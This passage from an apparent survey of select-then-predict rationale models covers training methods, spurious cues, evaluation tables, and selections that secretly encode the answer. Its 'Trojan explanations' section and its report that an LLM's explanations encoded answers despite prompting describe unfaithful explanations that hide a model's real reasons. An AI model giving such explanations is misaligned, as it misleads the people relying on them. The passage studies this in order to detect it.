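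In one setting, λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006. The penalty for selecting the six-word phrase about the colour is 6 × 0.0003 for its length plus 2 × 0.0006 for its two ends. The total is 0.0030, about the same as for a rating error of a quarter of a star. The penalty would be 0.0090 for six separate words, equivalent to an error of nearly half a star, and at least 0.0435 for all 145 words of an average review, equivalent to an error of just over one star.

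### Learning to make yes-or-no choices

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. This doesn't work for the selector, because a word is either selected or not. A tiny change to the selector's parameters nearly always leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally the change adds or drops a word, which changes the loss abruptly.

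Lei and colleagues had the selector output a probability for each word, and minimised the expected cost. Probabilities vary smoothly, so the expected cost has a useful gradient. Calculating it exactly would require running the predictor on every possible selection. Instead, they drew a few selections at random and averaged

cost(z) × ∂ log p(z given x)/∂θ,

where z is a sampled selection, x is the review and θ stands for the selector's parameters. This technique, called REINFORCE, uses the cost of each sampled selection but never has to differentiate through the choice of words.

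Suppose the selector has only one word to decide on and picks it with probability p = 0.5. The loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.09 without it, so the expected loss is 0.09 − 0.08p. Its gradient with respect to p is −0.08, so training should raise p. A sample that includes the word gives a gradient estimate of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a sample that omits it gives −0.09/0.5 = −0.18. These average to the true gradient of −0.08, but the first estimate has the wrong sign.

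Such noise can make training erratic when a text has over a hundred words. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found REINFORCE "quite unstable". The selections made by Lei and colleagues' model were poor for the first few passes through the data, then became accurate.

### Results on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspects of the beer it described. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects.

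| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (support vector machine) | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Select-then-predict model | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The differences are large, but the measure is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts, including "the". *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), by Yu, Chang and others, adds that each aspect is often covered in a single sentence, which makes the task relatively easy. The results measure plausibility and don't show that the selector chose the words for the right reason.

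The choice of training data also helped. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its look, and the average correlation between ratings of different aspects was 63.5%. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so for each aspect they trained it on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen to weaken the correlation. The figures therefore don't show how well the method would do on the unfiltered reviews.

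The second experiment, which didn't depend on human marks, used questions from a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The model had to find similar questions, and was scored on mean average precision, which is highest when all the similar questions come first in the ranking. It scored 54.6 with about 12% of the words and 53.0 with the full body of the question, so a selection can be at least as useful as a long text full of irrelevant detail. With the title alone, it scored 60.0. Some of the selected text consisted of error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help to identify a problem.

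### Letting gradients through the mask

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) removed the need for REINFORCE by allowing mask values between 0 and 1. The model draws a number between 0 and 1, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so exact zeros and ones occur regularly. In the paper's example distribution, about 16% of the values are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest lie in between.

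The selector controls the shape of the mask value's distribution, and the randomness comes from a separate random number. For a given random number, the mask value changes smoothly with the selector's parameters, except where it reaches 0 or 1, so gradient descent can train the selector directly.

They also let the user set the share of text to select. Training adjusts the penalties until the average selection reaches that share, so the user doesn't have to find λ₁ and λ₂ by trial and error. When the model selected the same share of text as Lei and colleagues' model, precision rose to 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate.

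Fractional values make the explanation harder to read. If a fraction is more likely than either 0 or 1, the trained model uses a fraction, and the predictor receives a weakened version of the word. A faithful selection must include that word, but a plain highlight doesn't show that it was weakened.

### Controlling the length

Lei and colleagues' length penalty charges the same for every word, however short the selection already is. Paranjape and colleagues found that penalties of this kind tend to shorten selections at the expense of accuracy. Their alternative minimises

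prediction loss + β Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π),

where pⱼ is the probability of selecting sentence j and π is the target share of sentences. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a target of 10%, a sentence that the selector is certain to choose costs 2.30, and one that it is certain to omit costs 0.11. A probability of exactly 0.10 costs nothing. The penalty therefore stops pushing a sentence's probability down once it reaches the target.

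Paranjape and colleagues derive this penalty from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data that keeps as little information about the input as possible while preserving what is needed for the prediction. They replace REINFORCE with Gumbel-Softmax, another way to separate the randomness from the selector's parameters. After training, the model always selects the top fraction π of the sentences, regardless of how many are relevant.

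They also tested how much a few human marks would help. For a quarter of the training examples, they replaced the length penalty with a penalty for giving a low probability to sentences that people had marked. On a fact-checking dataset, this raised the F1 score for overlap with human marks from 42.7 to 63.9. On film reviews, the score rose only from 27.5 to 28.2.

### A second predictor for the unselected text

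None of these objectives penalises the selector for leaving out evidence. In the invented review "superb acting, brilliant script", selecting only "superb" keeps the selection short and is nearly enough to predict the sentiment, so "brilliant" might never appear in the explanation.

Yu and colleagues add a second predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector has to make this difficult, so it gains by including all the useful evidence. Their objective adds the penalty

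max(Lₚ − L_c + h, 0),

where Lₚ is the first predictor's loss, L_c is the second predictor's loss and h is the required gap between them.

Suppose h is 1, the correct label is "positive", and both predictors give the same probabilities as the invented classifier. If the selector picks only "superb", the first predictor's loss is −log 0.90, or 0.11. The second predictor still receives "brilliant", so its loss is only 0.16, and the penalty is 0.94. If the selector picks both adjectives, the losses are 0.05 and 1.20, and the penalty is 0.

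Yu and colleagues also have the selector predict the label from the full text before choosing words, so that it has a definite answer to support. They acknowledge that this makes encoding easier, and rely on the second predictor to discourage encoding. In their example, a reviewer calls a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". Without the second predictor, the model selected only a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no". With it, the selection included "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

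### Training the two parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoided the difficulty of joint training by training the networks separately. Their method, FRESH, scores the words with a saliency method such as attention or gradients, then uses a cut-off to select words by score. A new predictor is then trained on the selected words alone. FRESH needs no sampling and works with any saliency method.

The saliency scores don't have to be faithful to the model that produced them, because they are used only to choose text for the new predictor, and the claim of faithfulness concerns that predictor. The selection is therefore not reliable evidence about the first model, so FRESH, like the network of Bassan and colleagues, can't explain a classifier already in use. The new predictor also can't correct the selector if the scores consistently miss something important.

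### How the criterion can prefer a spurious cue

When Lei and colleagues' model looks for the selection that gives the best predictions, it is in effect maximising mutual information:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y given Z),

where Y is the label, Z is the selection and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers call this the maximum mutual information criterion. It favours whichever part of the input tells most about the label, even if that part has no sensible connection with it.

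Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic," where the task is to predict the rating for smell. Suppose good and bad ratings are equally common, and the sentence about smell agrees with the rating in 85% of reviews, because some reviewers describe smells vaguely, while the sentence about taste agrees with it in 90%. The sentence about smell then carries 0.39 bits of information about the rating, and the one about taste carries 0.53. A selector limited to one sentence should therefore choose the one about taste.

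Plyler and Chi consider the reverse case, in which smell agrees with the rating 90% of the time and taste 85%. The criterion now favours the right sentence, but a selector trained on only 35 reviews would still choose taste about 27% of the time, because in a sample that small, taste can agree with the rating more often by chance.

A selection that relies on a spurious cue can still accurately show what the predictor used, as with the film-review classifier that relied on the director's name. It misleads only when someone reads it as evidence of what makes a beer smell good, or of what another model would use.

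Plyler and Chi correct the model by changing its training data. For each review, a program rewrites the selected text to fit the opposite label. For example, they add "This beer smells terrible. It tastes fantastic." to the dataset with a negative label, so the taste sentence no longer helps to predict the smell rating. They then train a new selector on the enlarged dataset and repeat the process. Their analysis shows that the errors shrink with each round only if the first selector's error rate is low enough. Above a certain rate, the process moves towards the spurious cue instead.

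### Selecting what the network responds to

Another weakness of the criterion is diminishing marginal returns (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking Free from MMI*). Once the selector has found enough evidence for a good prediction, further evidence barely lowers the loss. In the "superb" review, selecting "superb" lowers the loss from 1.20 to 0.11. Adding "brilliant" lowers it only to 0.05, so training does little to make the selector include it.

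Liu and colleagues used reviews of beer aroma to measure how accuracy depends on how many of the words marked by people are present. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the marked words were present, adding the rest improved accuracy much less.

Their alternative trains the selector on how strongly the network responds to a selection, without using the prediction at all. The predictor first turns the selected words into a list of numbers, Enc(Z). The selector minimises

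−log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂,

where ‖·‖₂ is the length of that list as a vector. The predictor still learns to predict the label from the selection in the usual way.

Liu and colleagues reason that a trained network responds to only some of the patterns an input could contain. For example, a simple layer that takes two features, a and b, might output 3a. It would output 3 for a = 1, b = 0, but 0 for a = 0, b = 1, because it doesn't use b. They argue that, similarly, words containing patterns the network has learned will produce a long vector and irrelevant words a short one. In their test, the vector's length grew faster and faster as more of the marked words became available.

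The table shows the overlap with human marks, measured by F1, when the models selected about 15% of the text.

| Dataset | Mutual information | Vector length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Combining the two objectives worked best, probably because the prediction loss guides the selector better early in training, when it has found little of the evidence. The improvements are modest on three of the four datasets, and are again gains in plausibility. A strong response also doesn't show which label a word supports, or whether the response affects the prediction. But the predictor still receives only the selection, so the original guarantee holds.

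### The cost in accuracy

Select-then-predict models usually make more errors than models that read everything. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled 25 comparisons from earlier papers and their own experiments. The number of errors rose by anything from 0% to 199%, and in half of the comparisons by 20% or more. These are relative increases, so a rise from 5 errors per hundred inputs to 6 counts as 20%. Seven of the nine datasets have results for all three methods, and the table shows four of these:

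| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Reading comprehension | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 22% | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 13% | 199% | 75% | 85% |
| FRESH | 15% | 50% | 0% | 10% |

The underlying networks differ between results, so the table can't show which method is best. It does show that the loss in performance is hard to predict for a new task.

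Paranjape and colleagues ran experiments that help explain the loss. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, in every version and scored the predictions by F1.

| Input to the predictor | Fact-checking | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 89.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 |
| Selection, ordinary length penalty | 83.1 | 59.7 | 78.6 |
| Selection, information bottleneck | 84.7 | 62.1 | 84.0 |
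| Selection, with human marks for 25% of training examples | 88.8 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| Human-marked passages only | 91.8 | 76.6 | 97.0 |

Predictors that received only the passages marked by people did better than those that received the full text. Much of the loss in performance therefore seems to come from selecting the wrong text rather than from having less of it. The comparison somewhat favors the human marks, because the annotators marked passages that supported the correct answer, and a model in use doesn't have that help. Partial human marks nearly closed the gap on two datasets, but on film reviews the model remained 5.6 points behind.

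Another way to avoid the loss of accuracy is to let the predictor read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg propose predicting from the full text first, then choosing a selection from which the same model makes the same prediction. Accuracy can't fall, because the explanation comes after the prediction. But the selection may be only one of many sufficient subsets, like those Carter and colleagues' search returns. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also predict from the full text, and train the selector with penalties for low sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Neither approach guarantees that the unselected text had no effect on the prediction.

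### Resistance to added text

If a selector learns to skip irrelevant text, the model should be harder to distract. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this by inserting a sentence that shouldn't change the answer, such as "The tea looks horrible." in a positive review of a beer. It compared an ordinary BERT classifier with two select-then-predict models: the one by Paranjape and colleagues, and SPECTRA, which selects text without random sampling. The table gives scores before and after the insertion, with the scores after it averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text.

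| Dataset | Full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

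Chen and colleagues emphasise that the select-then-predict models lost fewer points on four of the five datasets. But on question answering, the full-text model still outscored the select-then-predict model after the insertion, because it had started much higher. The benefit is clear on beer reviews, where the full-text model fell below the 68.9% it would have scored by always guessing the more common label.

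The hotel reviews show how the defence fails. The information-bottleneck model selected the adjective in the inserted sentence "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5% of the time. Those words matter when rating a hotel's cleanliness, and the selector hadn't learned to ignore them when they described something else. When the adjective was "old" or "new", the model selected it half the time. The inserted sentence's position also mattered on question answering, where the same model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 with the sentence at the beginning, but only to 72.1 with it at the end.

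Chen and colleagues also found that training with human marks could make selectors easier to distract. On the reading-comprehension dataset, the model trained with human marks selected the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the model trained without them. The model trained with marks agreed better with people on ordinary text, so agreement with human marks was a poor predictor of how the selector would behave on altered text.

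Inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them worked better. This raised the information-bottleneck model's fact-checking score after the misleading insertion from 82.6 to 87.0, with almost no loss on ordinary text.

### Whether large language models use this design

Select-then-predict training still seems to be limited to small models with a single task. Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments used recurrent networks, BERT and a small graph network. They found that these models' selections were similar in quality to those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, but they didn't retrain Llama to predict only from its selections. Plyler and Chi used a large language model to write two of their eight datasets and trained a lightweight classifier on them.

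The loss of accuracy is one likely reason. Another is that a general-purpose model writes long answers one token at a time, and each token may depend on different parts of the prompt and of the answer so far. Selecting text once per input is therefore better suited to predicting a star rating than to writing a page of text. Liu and colleagues suggest a more limited use, in which a small model selects the relevant text from a dataset and developers fine-tune a large model on only that text. This might keep some irrelevant or harmful material out of the training data, but the large model would still read its whole input when making predictions.

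## Detecting and preventing selections that encode the answer

A select-then-predict model can be accurate even if its selections contain almost no evidence. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a method called L2X to classify handwritten digits from one pixel of each image, and it got 96.0% right. When a separately trained evaluator was given the same pixels, it got 11.4% right, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

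L2X did so well because its selector reads the whole image and can identify the digit by itself. It then picks a pixel whose position stands for that digit, perhaps one near the top for a 3 and one near the bottom for a 7. The predictor trains alongside the selector, so it learns which digit each position stands for and can ignore the pixel's brightness. This is called encoding because the choice of pixel, rather than its appearance, conveys the answer.

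L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train one selector for all inputs, so explaining a new input is very fast. With L2X, the user sets the number of units to select. INVASE makes a separate choice for each unit and penalizes every unit selected, as Lei and colleagues' model does. Both methods train the selector and predictor together to predict the label from few units.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this objective can favour encoding. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many units as classes, and every extra unit raises the penalty, the best solution selects at most one unit per input. The proof relies on counting the possible selections. A digit image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 ways to select one pixel, more than enough to identify ten digits. Allowing up to two pixels gives 307,721 possible selections, enough to also encode degrees of uncertainty, such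 as "probably a 4 but possibly a 9".

The length penalty is meant to make explanations easier to read, but it also encourages selections that encode the answer, because a code usually needs fewer units than real evidence does.

### Leaving out the feature that decides which rule applies

The same objective can produce an explanation that looks sensible but omits something important. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient's level is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to how severe the disease is. If the level is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful.

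A selector can show the heart scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives. Selecting the troponin test as well would add to the length penalty without improving the prediction, so the selector learns to leave it out, even though the test mattered for every patient.

Jethani and colleagues call troponin a control flow feature because its only role is to determine which other features count. They prove that joint training favours leaving such features out whenever the label comes from a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features. A doctor would quickly notice that one pixel in the corner of an image explains nothing, but would be much less likely to suspect a heart scan shown without the troponin blood test.

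### Checking selections with random masks

An evaluator can detect encoding only if it hasn't learned the code. Training a new predictor on the finished selections doesn't help, because it can learn the code just as the original predictor did. Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, EVAL-X, trains on random selections in which each unit has a 50% chance of being visible, regardless of the input. The choice of visible units then carries no information about the label, so the evaluator has to rely on their values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true probability of each label given any visible subset. To explain an existing model's predictions, one would train the evaluator on those predictions instead of the true labels.

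Jethani and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 11 features, which have 2,048 possible subsets. They trained a separate model for each subset and compared the results with those of EVAL-X. EVAL-X scored the selections slightly lower but ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order.

That check is not feasible for 784 pixels. Random masks leave about 392 pixels visible and practically never just one, so a single pixel is an unfamiliar input for EVAL-X. The figure of 11.4% may therefore be a little too low, but one pixel could not support anything near 96% unless its selection encoded the answer.

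REAL-X uses random masks to prevent encoding during training. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to choose a few units from which that predictor can predict the label accurately. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn to infer the label from which units were selected. One can finish training the predictor before training the selector.

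For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which optimises its selector as REAL-X does but trains the two networks jointly. For each method, the table shows the percentage of digits that its own predictor and EVAL-X each classified correctly from the same selections.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
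| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

A model given the whole image scored 97.8%. BASE-X sometimes selected only a few pixels, or none at all, for a 1 or a 7. INVASE selected much the same pixels whatever the digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. REAL-X selected pixels along the digit or in regions that distinguish it from other digits. Its score still fell by 7 points under EVAL-X, although EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor. Perhaps the selector had learned to exploit quirks of its own predictor.

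The comparison puts L2X at a disadvantage. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the full model's accuracy. L2X could meet that condition with one pixel by encoding the answer in its selection, and it might have included more real evidence with 50 or 100 pixels. But many users would choose a setting in a similar way, looking for the shortest explanation that keeps the accuracy.

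The tests on synthetic data measure how often each method selects the control feature. In three datasets, this is the eleventh feature, whose sign determines which of the other ten affect the label. The table gives each method's lowest and highest percentages across the datasets.

| Measure | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs for which the method selected the control feature | 100 | 24.3–61.5 | 37.6–47.2 | 24.5–35.0 |
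| Relevant features that it selected | 93.5–98.4 | 78.5–81.1 | 80.4–86.3 | 75.6–84.7 |
| Selected features that were irrelevant | 2.6–10.7 | 19.0–22.0 | 1.1–3.1 | 1.1–1.6 |

In theory, the joint methods should never select the control feature. They sometimes did because training was imperfect, or because L2X had to select a fixed number of features, which was more than it needed. REAL-X always selected the control feature, but it also included more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X.

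EVAL-X is much worse at detecting an omitted control feature than at detecting a one-pixel code. On the first dataset, its accuracy was 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.4% with L2X's, even though L2X selected the control feature for only 24.3% of inputs. A good EVAL-X score is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is missing from the selections.

Jethani and colleagues also trained the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this condition by comparing the heart's width with the chest's, so a useful selection should show the edges of both. Given L2X's selections, its own predictor was right for 75.0% of the test images, but EVAL-X was right for only 54.0%. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where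 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

The radiologists' ranking measures plausibility, but it is more relevant here than usual because a doctor who doesn't know the code can't make a diagnosis from an encoded selection. The ranking doesn't show that REAL-X's predictor compared the two widths as a doctor would.

### A definition of encoding

The one-pixel digits and the missing blood test look like separate problems. A definition by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, shows what they have in common. It uses conditional dependence: a selection encodes if the label still depends on which units the selector chose once the values of those units are known. A selection S with values x_S is free of encoding if

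P(y given x_S and the fact that the selector chose S) = P(y given x_S).

Suppose a selector shows a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. Nearly all reviews contain a comma, so a review with one still has about a 50% chance of being positive, but that chance rises to 100% once we know the selector chose the comma.

The heart scan explanation fails the same test. Suppose 3% of patients with a certain scan result die, but 8% of those who also have abnormal troponin do. The selector shows the scan only when troponin is abnormal, so the selection indicates a higher risk than the scan alone does. Without the definition, a reader might accept this explanation because the scan is real evidence.

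Puli and colleagues show that a selection without encoding must contain every informative input used to choose it, a property they call "what you see is what you get". Unlike accuracy, this property assures readers that the selection didn't depend on informative words left out of it.

The definition can also be used to judge the tests themselves. Puli and colleagues prove that several existing scores, including EVAL-X, can fail to rank selections that don't encode the answer above those that do, and they propose a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly. When they applied STRIPE-X to a large language model's explanations of film-review sentiment, they found encoding even though they had prompted the model to avoid it. Encoding can therefore occur even when no selector and predictor are trained together.

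### Encoding in text

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for encoding in FRESH and in the text models of Lei et al. and Bastings et al. They trained another classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, a string of zeros and ones with no words. The table gives this classifier's accuracy as a percentage. Cells are blank where training did not converge.

| Dataset | Guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
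|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | | 58.4 |
| News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.0 | | 9.5 | 11.1 |

The mask predicts the decision better than guessing in every case, though only slightly better for Lei and colleagues' model on clinical trials. Training FRESH's predictor separately doesn't prevent encoding, because the predictor can still learn a code from the finished selections.

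These figures don't prove that the predictors used the masks, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A mask can be informative even if the selector hasn't learned to encode the answer in it. It has one digit per word, so it reveals the length of the text, and positive reviews might be shorter. Critics might also tend to put praise at the end and complaints in the middle. Puli and colleagues' definition depends on whether the mask adds information beyond the selected words, which can't be tested with a classifier that sees only the mask.

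In another experiment, a classifier received only the length of a text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On film reviews, it predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 57.8% of the time from the selections and 51.2% from the full reviews. These features were more informative after selection, which is hard to explain if the selector was only removing irrelevant text. A selector can also encode the answer by selecting nothing relevant for one class, so that a lack of evidence indicates that class.

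Jacovi and Goldberg call all of these Trojan explanations. A reader can see that a lone comma is a strange reason for a decision, but it is harder to spot a selector that bases its decision on one phrase and shows another. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also been trained on human highlights, which tend to avoid such words, it could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor.

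In the full dataset, "disappointed" is an unreliable cue because phrases such as "not disappointed" are common. But this selector shows the word only after choosing a negative label, so the word is a very reliable cue for the predictor. The explanation makes the error look like an innocent misreading, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction. Training on human highlights makes this failure more likely because it rewards the selector for showing acceptable words, regardless of why it selected them.

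### Reading a selection as a summary or as evidence

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people can reasonably read a selection as a summary or as evidence. A summary contains everything that informed the decision, and the selector chooses it before there is an answer. Evidence supports a decision that the model has already made, possibly based on other text as well.

The difference matters when someone disputes a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder, which a model rates as positive. If the highlighted text fairly summarizes the whole review, a customer can argue about how the model weighed it. If only the word "nice" is highlighted, the customer can't tell whether the holder's sturdiness affected the rating, because the selector may have used that information without highlighting it.

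The selector in a select-then-predict model is trained on the final task, so it may already have determined the answer when it selects text. The selection therefore may not be a true summary of the input, though it appears to be one. It isn't evidence for an earlier decision either, because the model formally makes its decision only after the selection. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a true summary would need a selector with no access to the task, and they knew of no model with one.

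One remedy is to predict from the full text first, then select words and present them as evidence for that prediction. The selector can't influence the decision because it acts afterwards. A check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from the selected words alone, and the predictor trains partly on randomly masked text so that short selections resemble its training data.

Many selections can pass this check, so Jacovi and Goldberg let the user narrow the question by naming another class and marking the words that seem to support it. If the predictor chooses that class from the marked words, the program searches for the smallest addition that restores the original prediction. In one example, a model had labelled a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. Given the story without its headline, the model correctly predicted business. Adding back any one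 of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error. A developer would then know that a single word in the headline could outweigh the body of the story.

As Jacovi and Goldberg say, the remedy doesn't guarantee that the selection includes all the evidence. It also doesn't guarantee that the selection is informative, since "Nice" would pass the check for the book holder. Nor does it prevent a selector from leaving out an embarrassing reason. If the predictor relies on "Iran" but would also predict "negative" from "disappointed" alone, then "disappointed" passes the check and the reader never sees "Iran". Masking "disappointed" in the input would expose the omission, because the prediction would stay negative.

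The check is too easy to pass if the predictor gives the same answer for a blank text, so it is worth running the predictor on a blank text too. The same problem arises with the default decisions in Carter and colleagues' search.

### Correlations that the selector creates

A selector can begin encoding the answer by accident. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a beer review for which a model selected a single full stop and correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance. Full stops don't indicate good or bad beer, so the selector had created this correlation itself, whereas the cue in Plyler and Chi's example, a sentence about taste, came from the data.

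Suppose every review contains full stops and half the reviews are positive. By chance, an untrained selector picks a full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Among the reviews where it does so, 60% are positive, so the predictor learns to favour "positive" when it receives a full stop. The selector can then reduce the loss by picking full stops more often in positive reviews and less often in negative ones, which strengthens the correlation. In symbols, P(y given T) = P(y) for the pattern T in the original data, but P(y given T and g) can differ from P(y) when a selector g determines whether T is visible.

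Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, but a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections. The researchers conclude that the first predictor had learned to rely on meaningless patterns.

The experiment is less conclusive than these numbers make it look. The first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may just have memorised the training examples. Short fragments are also unfamiliar to a predictor trained only on full reviews, so 58% may understate how much sentiment they contain. Still, a predictor that fits noise this easily will give the selector misleading feedback.

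One fix adds an attacker, a second selector that searches the same review for words or punctuation that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 answer on whatever the attacker selects, so it stops treating a full stop as a sign of a positive review.

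The obvious worry is that a negative review may also contain real praise, which the attacker will find. Suppose "lovely" turns up in a share a of positive reviews and a share b of negative ones, and that the selector and the attacker always pick it. The predictor learns to answer 100% positive in the first case and 50% in the second, so with balanced classes its answer settles at

(a × 1 + b × 0.5) / (a + b).

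This value is at least 0.75 if "lovely" is no more common in negative reviews than in positive ones. The predictor still gives the right answer, but with less confidence.

The table shows the overlap between the models' selections and human marks, measured by F1, when the models selected about 10% of the text. The standard model is the one from Lei and colleagues.

| Dataset | Standard model | With attacker |
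|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The gains are consistent, but all the text experiments used a single random starting point, and overlap with human marks measures only plausibility. The attacker's success rate is more direct evidence. The attacker fooled the standard predictor most of the time, but only about half the time after the predictor had trained against it, which is about the rate expected from a predictor that treats the attacker's words as uninformative.

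### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, also train against an adversary, but they derive a minimum for how informative the selections must be. Their system has a helpful selector called Merlin, an adversarial selector called Morgana and a classifier called Arthur. Arthur receives a selection with no label showing which selector it came from, and can output "don't know".

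Suppose the task is to distinguish photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can break it by selecting the sky from a photograph of a boat. To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin then has to select the boat.

Two error rates measure how well this works, and anyone can estimate them on test data. In the worse of the two classes, ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer from Merlin's selection, and ε_s is how often Morgana fools Arthur into the wrong one. The guarantee concerns precision, the average chance that another input containing the same selected feature belongs to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

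precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)),

where B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, α compares Morgana's success at finding the features that Merlin uses with Merlin's own, and κ measures a kind of imbalance in how features cluster. If both error rates are 5% and the other three quantities are 1, precision is at least 90%.

The guarantee weakens as κ grows, as an example with 14 pictures shows. One class has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures of a single fish and one of six fruit. Each individual fruit and fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%. Yet Merlin can use any fruit to signal the first class and any fish to signal the second, and this fails on only two of the 14 pictures. κ is 6 in this example. With error rates of 5%, a κ of 6 lowers the guaranteed precision from 90% to 71%.

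Wäldchen and colleagues cannot confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is. In their tests on pairs of digits, such as 2 and 4, the measured precision was always above the bound they calculated under this assumption. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections, but much too low to be useful for very small ones. They also note that the safeguard Yu and colleagues added, a second predictor that reads the unselected text, would fail on the fish and fruit example.

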